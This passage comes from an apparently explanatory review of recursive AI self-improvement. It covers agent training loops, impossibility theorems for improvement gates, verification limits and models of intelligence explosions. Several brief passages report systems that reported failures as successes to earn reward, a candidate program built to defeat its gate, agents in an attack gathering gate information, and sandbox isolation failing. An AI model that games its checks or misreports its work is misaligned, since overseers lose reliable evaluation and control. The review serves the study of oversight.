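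Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and said they took months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. It also reported that the system had found better rules for managing a cache in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. These separate gains are useful, but they don't show how much faster the whole loop has become.

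People still do an important part of the work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator, and that providing one can be hard. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Weeks of training without people

A system at Amazon took on the bigger job of post-training a language model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Post-training makes a model that has already learned from text better at particular kinds of work. Shi, He and colleagues (2026) report in *A-Evolve-Training* that they entered the resulting model in a public competition on logical puzzles.

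The system ran for several weeks without human intervention. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from the same human-checked training code. One agent reran the standard recipe to measure random variation, and the other seven tried different changes, such as a new mix of data. Another agent collected the results, and a "meta agent" used them to rewrite the search policy for the next round. The meta agent could not edit its own top-level rules, and no winning recipe ever replaced the original training code. An earlier version had specialised agents that built on one another's unfinished work, but it failed because unnoticed variations accumulated and made the results hard to compare.

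The agents had an internal test and could also see the competition's public leaderboard:

| Round | Best internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The system ranked eighth of roughly 4,000 entries in June 2026, and the best human entry scored 0.87. The system's leaderboard gains shrank from 0.02 per round to 0.01.

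In round 3, the internal score stopped being a good proxy for the leaderboard score. The agents had raised the internal score mostly by training on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's main weakness, but the leaderboard score barely changed. When they gave those puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The meta agent then asked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score.

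This is a good example of a loop detecting that its proxy has failed. Shi and colleagues present it as a discovery by the system, but the meta agent's fixed, human-written rules already required it to trust the leaderboard over the internal score and to monitor the gap between them. The leaderboard is a proxy too, and agents that consult it every round can gradually overfit to it. The result comes from a single run on one model and one benchmark. The trained model never took over any agent's job, so the recursion was limited to the search policy.

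*EvoMaster* (2026) includes a smaller example, which shows that some gains in such work are mundane. An agent was post-training a Google model to answer difficult science questions, and it read the evaluator's code before it began. The first model it trained copied the instructions and gave no answers. After the agent changed the format of the training data, the final model scored 30 percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent on this four-choice test, so most of the improvement came from getting the model to answer at all.

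### How the loops fail

A system that learns from its own judgement can reinforce its own mistakes, which Chen and colleagues call a self-confirming loop. A model that grades its own answers is likely to miss the errors it tends to make. If the reward also rises with the model's confidence, training strengthens the mistakes the model is most sure about. This can happen without deliberate cheating, although the survey also cites systems that reported failures as successes because their reward depended on finishing.

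Model collapse can happen even if nobody scores anything. In a result published in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output lose the rarer parts of the original data and degenerate. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in one sentence out of 1,000, and each new model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the last one. The chance that none of those sentences contains the phrase is

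0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37%.

If the phrase is missing from the training data, the next model can't learn it. By the tenth model, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84 percent. Adding fresh human text in every round could reintroduce the phrase. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, but that practical systems don't have to be purely closed. Nobody knows how much outside data is needed.

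The range of problems can also shrink in self-play, where one copy of a model sets problems and another solves them. The setter may learn to produce only the narrow kind of problem that earns a reward, leaving the solver little to learn. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's helps prevent a similar narrowing among agents, because every agent in it keeps some chance of being used to create new ones.

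A self-improvement loop can fail even with a good evaluator. The survey describes a study in which models trained on programming tasks were rewarded only when their code worked. Their success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, because of the training process itself. A loop can also keep scoring well on a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. The agent in the training-cost example could keep cutting a model's training cost long after the company had dropped its plans for that model. Chen and colleagues call this "frame lock-in" and think it is especially hard to detect because every signal inside the loop still looks good.

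### What the fixed parts guarantee

Some fixed parts give strong guarantees because they limit the system to choices that people already know are valid. Google's scheduling software first identifies the machines that can run a job, and AlphaEvolve's rule only ranks those machines. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine unable to run it. Similarly, AlphaEvolve changed how the Gemini training code divides up a calculation without changing the calculation itself.

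Testing a model once and freezing it does not cap what an agent built on it can do. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score more than doubled without any change to its model. A fixed evaluator keeps scores comparable from one version to the next, but cannot reveal harm that it doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that a loop judged only on benchmarks could amplify such problems over successive versions. They ran their agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with time limits and a record of every change, and found no harmful behaviour. Those protections depend on the agents staying isolated, and isolation failed in the 2026 security incidents.

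### When the system can change its evaluator

A fixed test can become too easy, and some work has no good test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets evaluators improve alongside the agents they judge.

The system divides the search into periods. During each period, one evaluator stays frozen and scores all the agents while rival evaluators develop in the background. At the end of the period, the system compares the evaluators on a fixed set of examples already labelled by tests or people. A rival replaces the frozen evaluator only if it is more accurate on these examples. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, since scores from different evaluators are not comparable. If each evaluator's measured accuracy is within η of its true accuracy, a replacement can be worse than the old evaluator by at most 2η. With η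 at two percentage points, an evaluator that is right 80 percent of the time could be replaced by one that is right 76 percent of the time.

On a programming benchmark called DeepSWE, the system evolved a code reviewer to supplement the ordinary tests. Its best agent passed 82.1 percent of unseen tasks. A search with a fixed evaluator had stopped finding better agents, and its best passed 75 percent. Both agents used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low-effort setting. Without an evolved harness, the model scored 68.8 percent at that setting.

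The evidence is weaker for writing research papers, which has no direct test. A panel of AI judges accepted 40.5 percent of the papers from the evolved writers, up from 21.8 percent for the baseline. The judges stayed fixed and were not used in the search, but they are still models and may share the evolved reviewers' biases. To correct reviewers that were too lenient towards machine-written papers, Iacob and colleagues collected AI-generated papers that a previous reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them.

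This system crosses the line Chen and colleagues draw, because it changes its own criteria, but it cannot change the labelled examples used to choose its next evaluator. If it could edit those too, its score might rise only because the test had become easier.

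## Can an automatic check keep a chain of self-changes safe?

The self-improving systems in the previous section kept changes that did well on tests, but tests can miss harm. A stricter check could require a proof that each change is an improvement. This works for properties that people can state precisely and the system can prove. But no program can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Even a check that is always right about the proxy score can approve a series of changes that each lower the true score.

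### Changing only what the machine can prove

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program begins with two parts. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, the environment as far as people understand it, and a utility function, which gives a number for how well things go. It looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

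expected utility of making the rewrite now > expected utility of leaving the code alone.

When it finds one, the program makes the rewrite, which can replace the proof searcher as well.

The right-hand side covers everything the unchanged program might do later, including finding a better rewrite, so the program changes itself only if changing now is better than waiting. A benchmark score doesn't account for what a program might do later. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that the coding scores of self-editing agents are a poor measure of their potential to improve further.

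In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with 100 years to live could use 10 of them to build faster hardware. It can do this only if it proves that the gain outweighs the lost time. It can even change its utility function, but only if the new function is better according to the old one. This protects the original goal, even if people chose it badly.

The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, and finding a proof can take an extremely long time. Schmidhuber's search method gives each proof-finding program a share of the running time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are 10 possible instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, its share is one part in 10²⁰. A program that needs a million steps would then succeed after roughly 10²⁶ steps, or about three years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second. The method is optimal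 in the sense that this delay is a constant factor, though that factor can be enormous.

The proof that these changes are optimal also assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. This becomes a practical problem when the machine tries to hand over to a successor that relies on the same axioms.

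### Trusting a successor's proofs

An agent can't check every action of a more capable successor in advance. If it could predict those actions in detail, it would already be as capable as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle. The agent therefore needs a general reason to trust the successor's decisions.

Suppose the agent acts only when it has proved in a formal system T that an action is safe, and the successor would follow the same rule. To approve the handover, the agent has to prove that any action the successor proves safe in T really is safe. The agent already relies on such proofs itself, but by Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T can already prove P.

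If T could prove the trust statement for every action, it could prove it for deleting the backups, and Löb's theorem would then give a proof that deleting the backups is safe. T could prove every other action safe in the same way, so its proofs would be worthless. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system than its own, but then the system gets weaker with each generation.

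Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that naive attempts to get around the obstacle fail in their model. Some prevent an agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites. Others allow an agent to put off an important task forever. An agent that has to press a button eventually, for example, could prove that its successor will ensure the button gets pressed, and so not press it itself. If every successor does the same, the button is never pressed.

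The obstacle also affects standard logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several of them become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two that don't. Another partial solution replaces certainty with probabilities. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* concludes that the obstacle limits recursive self-improvement but doesn't rule it out, and accepts approximate trust over a limited period.

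Much of this may not apply to present systems, which don't choose their actions by proving theorems. MIRI's report concedes that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs, but defends such proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that an agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates, because they depend on assumed probabilities. This objection is strong for claims such as "this successor will benefit people", but weaker for claims about code, where the axioms can describe exactly what each instruction does.

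A fixed checker can also avoid the need for self-trust. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose behavior users can change while it runs. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but they must include a proof that programs that already worked will still give the same results. Lean's small proof checker examines the proof. In one example, the checker accepts a rule that treats a number placed before other numbers as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. It rejects a rule that would double every numerical result, because that would change what existing programs do.

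The same checker also examines the next proposal, so nobody has to trust the proposer or the new version's reasoning. The checker guarantees that the changes break nothing, which is much easier to define than improvement. Similarly, a commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about research on trusting successors, would rather keep one level of the system fixed and let the rest become very powerful than solve self-trust in full.

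### A candidate that does the opposite

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic gate could recognise improvement itself. They treat agents as programs and use the simplest possible true score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and prints 1, and 0 otherwise. The current agent prints 0, so a candidate is an improvement if it stops and prints 1. The gate is a program that reads the current agent and the candidate, and always stops with a decision to accept or reject.

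Now consider a candidate that contains a copy of the gate. It runs the gate on itself to find out what the gate decides, and then

- prints 0 if the gate accepts it
- prints 1 if the gate rejects it.

The candidate is no better than the current agent if the gate accepts it and a real improvement if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. The candidate can examine itself because Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that programs can use their own code as data. Such a candidate exists for every gate that always reaches a decision, so no such gate can accept all improvements and nothing else.

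The argument extends from this simple score to any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as two programs can score differently. Examples include average reward in a simulated world and the success rate on a benchmark.

Moser and colleagues prove that it is also impossible to build a searcher that always finds an improvement in a list that contains one. This seems easier than a gate's job because the searcher only has to find one improvement. They build a list whose first entry prints 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise, while all the other entries are copies of the current agent. If the searcher picks the first entry, it has picked a failure. If it picks anything else or gives up, it has missed the only improvement.

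Making a gate's decisions random doesn't help either. If a gate tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on every candidate, a second program could run it on every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority decision. That program would always be right, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists. The agents in the July 2026 attack were looking for the kind of information needed to build such a candidate. A system can also learn to predict what a hidden gate will decide from the gate's past decisions.

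A gate can keep half of the guarantee, never accepting a failure, by rejecting every change. A gate that requires proofs, like the Gödel machine's, also accepts some improvements, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many others.

### Does this mean nobody can contain a superintelligence?

A widely reported 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, uses similar mathematics to argue that no program can determine, for every other program, whether running it would harm people. If a harmful instruction is added to the end of any computation, a perfect harm checker would reveal whether that computation ever finishes. Determining whether a computation finishes is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case.

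Both results are closely related to Rice's theorem of 1953, which establishes that no program can take an arbitrary program and decide any non-trivial question about what it computes. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about gates nearly restates this theorem. They add the explicit bad candidate, the result about searching, and an account of which limits restore a guarantee.

The mathematics behind the 2021 claim is sound, but the title overstates the result. The argument doesn't depend on intelligence, since the checker also fails on a very simple program attached to a hard enough computation. Containment also doesn't require perfect prediction. A checker can refuse every program it can't prove harmless, though it will refuse many harmless ones. Spending limits and power switches don't depend on prediction. These measures can fail because of a configuration error or because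 someone persuades a guard to release the system, but those failures are unrelated to the halting problem.

In the Gödel machine paper, Schmidhuber gave a related reply to Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a finite life encounters only finitely many events.

### What limits on time and proposals restore

The guarantees hold again when the gate has fixed limits. In the version by Moser and colleagues, the gate takes at most B proposals, waits a fixed time for each, and runs each for at most T steps. The proxy score is 1 if the program prints 1 within T steps. Because the gate can try every proposal, it always finishes, accepts only programs with a better proxy score, and always finds one if the B proposals include any.

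This can be slow but is feasible. If a coding agent gets 10 minutes to write each of 1,000 proposals and each test may take up to an hour, the search takes at most about 49 days on one machine, or about half a day on 100 machines. The limits can also grow over time, as long as the gate can calculate them before it starts.

The candidate that does the opposite of the gate's verdict is no longer a problem, because it has to run the gate inside itself. The gate runs the candidate for up to T steps, so the gate takes more than T steps and the candidate runs out of time. The candidate gets a proxy score of 0, and the gate rejects it. With more time, the candidate would finish running the gate, get the rejection as output, and print 1. The gate has therefore rejected a true improvement, and its guarantee covers only the proxy score.

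For agents that interact with their surroundings, Moser and colleagues need a finite set of actions and observations, and exact probabilities for how the environment responds, in addition to a time limit. A simulated game can meet these conditions, but a company's network or a laboratory can't, so the gate has to work with estimates there.

### Ten tasks and five accepted updates

A gate's guarantee about the proxy score can hold at every step while the system gets steadily worse. Suppose an agent has ten tasks. The proxy score, which the gate measures, is the number of tasks the agent completes correctly within a time limit, and the true score is the number it completes correctly with as much time as it needs. At the start, the agent gets all ten right but exceeds the time limit on every one, so its proxy score is 0 and its true score is 10.

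Each update makes the agent fast on one more task and makes it fail one more task completely:

| Accepted updates | Correct and fast | Correct but slow | Wrong | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, even though each one lowers the true score and nobody has tried to deceive it. It can't detect the loss because a slow success and a failure look the same when the time runs out.

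Moser and colleagues recommend occasional longer tests. In this example, a long test after the second update would show a fall from 10 to 8, and the developer could restore the original version. They leave open how fast the loss could grow if the system adapts to the schedule of long tests.

In this example, the true score can never be lower than the proxy score, because every fast success is a real success. Once the two scores meet at 5, any further rise in the proxy score must raise the true score as well. This guarantee doesn't hold for a test that sometimes gives credit for wrong answers, such as a test suite that faulty code can pass. The proxy score could then reach 10 while the true score falls to zero.

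### How many safe changes can an imperfect gate accept?

Most real gates make mistakes in both directions. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a gate can keep the total risk limited while the system goes on changing forever. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and aₙ the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens sets two conditions:

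δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite.

The first leaves some chance that the system never accepts an unsafe change. The second means that it never stops accepting safe ones.

The conditions conflict if safe and unsafe changes look alike to the gate, because a gate that becomes stricter about unsafe changes also turns away more safe ones. Scrivens uses the inequality

aₙ ≤ C × δₙᵝ,

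where β is between 0 and 1, and both C and β depend on how much the two kinds of change overlap. Suppose the gate's evidence follows two bell curves, one for safe changes and one for unsafe changes, whose centres are one standard deviation apart. Then C = 2.72 and β = 2/3 are valid choices. If the gate lowers its risk as 1/n², its chance of accepting a safe change at step n is at most 2.72/n^(4/3). These chances add up to less than 10, so the gate will accept fewer than ten safe changes on average, however long it runs.

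Scrivens proves that the total is finite whenever the risk falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. If the risk falls more slowly but still has a finite sum, a gate might meet both conditions. A further result covers those cases by limiting how many safe changes any gate of this kind can accept in a fixed number of steps. If the total risk over a million steps is capped at 1, the gate can take a one-in-a-million risk at each step. With curves one standard deviation apart, it would accept about 87 safe changes even if all million proposals were safe. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a verifier that proves safety and accepts half of all safe changes.

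The figure of 87 depends very heavily on how well the gate can tell the changes apart, as Scrivens's formula shows:

| Distance between the curves (standard deviations) | Most safe changes accepted in a million steps |
|---|---|
| 0.091 | Fewer than 2 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | About 2,900 |
| 3 | About 40,000 |
| 5 | About 600,000 |

The first row uses the largest distance that Scrivens reports in tests on three physical systems, so the headline figure may understate the problem. But a gate with much better evidence could match the verifier.

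The verifier can work only after someone has confirmed that the original system is safe in a defined set of situations, measured its safety margin, and found a limit on how much a change to its settings can alter its behaviour. Suppose a robot's path stays at least 0.3 metres from every obstacle, and changing its settings shifts the path by at most 15 metres per unit of change. Any change smaller than 0.3/15 = 0.02 is then safe, and the verifier accepts it without a test.

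This makes the comparison uneven. The theorem about imperfect gates assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, but the verifier's region contains no unsafe changes. A simple rule that accepts everything in that region would do as well as the verifier. The gap between 87 and 500,000 therefore mostly measures the value of knowing a safe region in advance. Scrivens acknowledges that an ordinary classifier may succeed if developers first restrict changes to such a region.

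The count also doesn't measure how much the system improves. All 500,000 changes could lie within the same small distance of the starting point. Scrivens's formula allows a language model the size of Qwen-7B (about 7 billion parameters) about two training steps before someone has to verify a new starting point. In a test on GPT-2, a much smaller model, all 50 changes inside the region were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 outside it. "Safe" meant only that the model became no more than twice as bad on a standard measure of predicting text, and the limit on its behaviour came from sampling rather than a proof.

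Scrivens's results concern continuous changes to a system's parameters. They may not apply when a system edits its code or instructions, as many current agents do to improve themselves.

### When a system outgrows its test data

Even a fair test on fresh data can stop being informative if the system becomes too flexible. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) measures flexibility by VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. A system that separates points on a line with a polynomial of degree 9 can match any labelling of 10 points, so a perfect score on 10 points gives no evidence that it has learned anything.

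Suppose the system can raise the degree whenever this helps it fit the data. Each step looks like an improvement, but without a ceiling the system can always fit its examples and may do no better than chance on new ones. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-changing learner keeps a general guarantee of learning from enough data if and only if a fixed ceiling limits the capacity of everything it could turn into. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because a system that holds a single rule has almost no capacity at that moment, but its reachable capacity is unlimited if it can swap that rule for any other.

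Under the proposed remedy, a change must meet two conditions. The new version must beat the old one on separate test data by more than the possible sampling error plus a margin τ, and it must stay within a family of rules whose capacity people capped in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. For example, if the error starts at 30 percent, the best rule in the family has 10 percent error, and τ is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 20 changes.

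This would fail Scrivens's second condition because the system eventually stops changing. But each of the 20 changes improves the system, whereas Scrivens counts safe changes that may not improve it at all. For most tasks, it is reasonable to accept that improvement is guaranteed to end.

The check can require a lot of test data. For a family with a VC dimension of 100 and a 5 percent chance of error, the sampling error with 10,000 test examples is about 10 percentage points, ignoring a constant factor. A change would then have to improve the score by more than 20 points to pass. With a million examples, it would have to improve the score by more than 2 points.

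The guarantee also assumes that test and future data come from the same unchanging source. It covers even the worst possible source, so learning can still succeed without it, as it often does in neural networks with enough capacity to memorise their training data. The theorem is best read as a warning that a gain on test data is weaker evidence of improvement when the system can also expand the range of systems it could become.

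### What this means for real systems

The theorem about gates shows that a bad candidate exists for every gate, but not that a real system will ever propose it. The loops in the previous section had time limits and a finite number of proposals, so the impossibility result doesn't rule out judging their proxy scores correctly. The ten-task example is more relevant to them because it requires only that the proxy leave something out, as nearly every proxy does.

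Bad candidates will probably also become more common if the system learns from the gate. A developer can reduce this risk by hiding the gate's comments and scores from whatever proposes the changes. But the Darwin Gödel Machine improved by reading records of its own test attempts, and a system without such feedback would have much less information for finding improvements. It makes more sense to share one set of results with the system and withhold another for occasional checks.

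The guarantee by Wang and colleagues holds only if the system can't weaken the gate, and they describe three ways to ensure this. The gate can stay fixed, something outside the system can enforce it, or a further gate can check changes to it. The further gate would then need protection too, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. *Understanding Trust* similarly warns that a desirable property generally won't pass from one version to the next unless the other properties it depends on also pass.

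People outside the loop can help because they aren't limited to the gate's measure. They can bring in something it lacks, such as a longer test, a complaint from a user, or news that the company no longer needs the model. Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a program that always stops with an answer. This exclusion isn't evidence that people judge well. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that people may not fully understand their own goals either, so they can also approve the wrong successor.

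People can't review every change in a fast loop either. If one change in 20 is harmful and a reviewer examines 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one harmful change is 95 percent, assuming the reviewer recognises it. If one change in 1,000 is harmful, the chance is only 6 percent. Random review is therefore good for noticing steady drift but unreliable for catching a single disastrous change. A safer way to catch such a change is to decide in advance which changes always need a person's approval, starting with changes to the gate.

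## Could self-improvement run away, and where would it stop?

If every change a system makes to itself is a real improvement and nobody stops it, progress could fade, hold steady or accelerate, depending mostly on how much each improvement helps with the next. In the most extreme version of the standard model, capability becomes infinite on a particular date. Hardly anyone expects this to happen, but working out what it would require helps identify what would slow runaway self-improvement.

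### The standard growth equation

Let A measure how good AI systems are at AI research. The standard model assumes that A grows at the rate

dA/dt = kAʳ,

where k sets the overall pace and r determines how past progress affects future progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential, so A rises by the same percentage every year. If r is below 1, the percentage shrinks as A rises. If r is above 1, the percentage grows, and A goes to infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity.

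If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, small differences in r eventually matter a great deal:

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

After one year, the three paths are too close together to distinguish with a noisy measurement. None of them has a ceiling. With r at 0.8, A keeps rising forever, but more slowly than an exponential.

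The exponent r comes from an economic model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its basic productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth the same researchers can achieve by 29 percent.

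With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model slows down. But suppose AI systems do the research, and A is the amount of work they get out of each unit of computing power. With a fixed amount of computing power C, research labour is C × A, so it grows along with A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With λ at 0.7, a β of 0.5 gives the runaway path in the table, and a β of 0.9 gives the slowest one. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so that alone doesn't rule out an explosion.

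### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the model with L = C × A describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because the number of AI researchers keeps growing but they don't get any smarter. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. The equation hides this possibility because whenever r is above 1, its growth does both.

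A quantity A that grows at the rate A × log A eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite on every date. Starting from 2, it reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. Such growth could occur if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers rose.

The equation assumes that improvements feed back instantly, and under that assumption this is a narrow case. In practice, a new version takes time to design, train and test before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time. If every generation takes six months, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite by then, however large the gains are.

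A singularity therefore requires generations to get shorter. Suppose the first takes 6 months, the next 3, the next 1.5, and so on. The total is

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months,

so infinitely many generations fit into a year. Even if each one adds only a single unit to A, A passes every finite level before the year is over.

Now suppose each generation takes at least a month. The first three take 10.5 months in total and each later one takes a month, so there are four by the end of the first year and 16 by the end of the second. This minimum prevents a singularity, but progress can still be fast. If each generation doubles A, then A is 65,536 times its starting value after two years and keeps growing about 4,000-fold a year.

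Generation times also have to shrink quickly enough. If the nth generation takes 6/n months (6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on), the times approach zero, but their total grows without limit. Only finitely many generations then happen by any date, which rules out a singularity however large each generation's gains are. Ord proves that a singularity in this model requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to an infinite one.

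Generation times seem unlikely to approach zero. Ord notes that a loop that goes through new chip-making machines can take decades, and one that goes through the main training of a model takes months. An agent can rewrite its harness in seconds, but the gains are limited if the model stays the same. Ord therefore thinks a likely path is for growth to start at its human pace, speed up as AI shortens the loop, settle into a much faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and then level off.

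Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar speed limit using an idea from epidemics. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Likewise, an improvement in AI research amplifies itself if it leads to more than enough further progress to offset the growing difficulty of research. If this reproduction number is R and an improvement takes a time τ to come back as better research, small gains can't grow faster than

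ln R / τ.

With R at 2 and a six-month cycle, they double every six months at most. More chips and staff can bring the process closer to that limit, but exceeding it requires a shorter cycle or a higher R. Burtsev also shows that several companies can have a runaway process between them even if none has one alone. If each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gets another 0.4 from its rival's, the combined figure is 1.1.

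### Can anyone see a singularity coming?

Measurements over a few generations can't show whether growth will reach a singularity, because that depends on all the later generations. If A grows 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on, it is about 310 times as large after a year. This growth is faster than exponential, but it never reaches a singularity if the pattern continues.

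Whether improvement appears to run away also depends on the measure. Suppose a system's error rate falls from one task in 100 to one in 1,000 and then to zero. The average number of tasks between errors goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while the success rate rises only from 99 to 100 percent. Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves rather like the number of tasks between errors. It could become infinite because a model had mastered every kind of task in the test, even if people were still better at some other tasks.

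### How far can thinking replace computing power?

Both people and AI agents need compute to test their ideas when they do AI research. If AI multiplies the labour but not the number of chips, the compute available for experiments might limit the pace of progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

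Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. If σ is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually stops extra labour from helping. Suppose labour rises 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed, and both have equal weight in the formula. The effective amount of research then rises about 330-fold if σ is 2.58, twofold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is zero.

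If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires λ to be larger than β. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. Human researchers alone could then produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

In data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. A simple comparison of these changes gives a σ of 2.58, which suggests that compute wouldn't hold back an explosion.

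But the largest models were growing too, so the companies may have needed the extra compute just to keep running experiments close to the size of those models. When Whitfill and Wu count these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimate σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that compute would be a severe bottleneck.

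The two results come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The data on research compute are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments rather than final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't affect σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but a true ratio that changed over time could distort both estimates. The study shows what the dispute depends on but can't settle it.

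Whitfill and Wu are also among the authors of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which looks at the whole feedback loop. Its main condition for acceleration without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, is

return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1.

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. A threefold gain in efficiency corresponds to about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. For such a gain to lead to another of the same size, each point has to raise research productivity by roughly 15 percent. They roughly estimate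 that each point raises it by 9 percent, though they think this figure has been rising.

Even if the product passes 1, it may not stay there. If training code already runs at 50 percent of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, by Cunningham and Shetty (2026), compares an agent working on an algorithm to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples, because agents have so far tended to find the easier improvements. Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be useful. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability stops rising once algorithms need more compute than is available for training.

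Money can loosen these limits, because more capable AI earns more and companies can spend the income on chips and data. This makes the loop stronger but also slower, since chips and data centres take time to build. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill review the possible bottlenecks and don't find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

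### Would AI run out of things to learn from?

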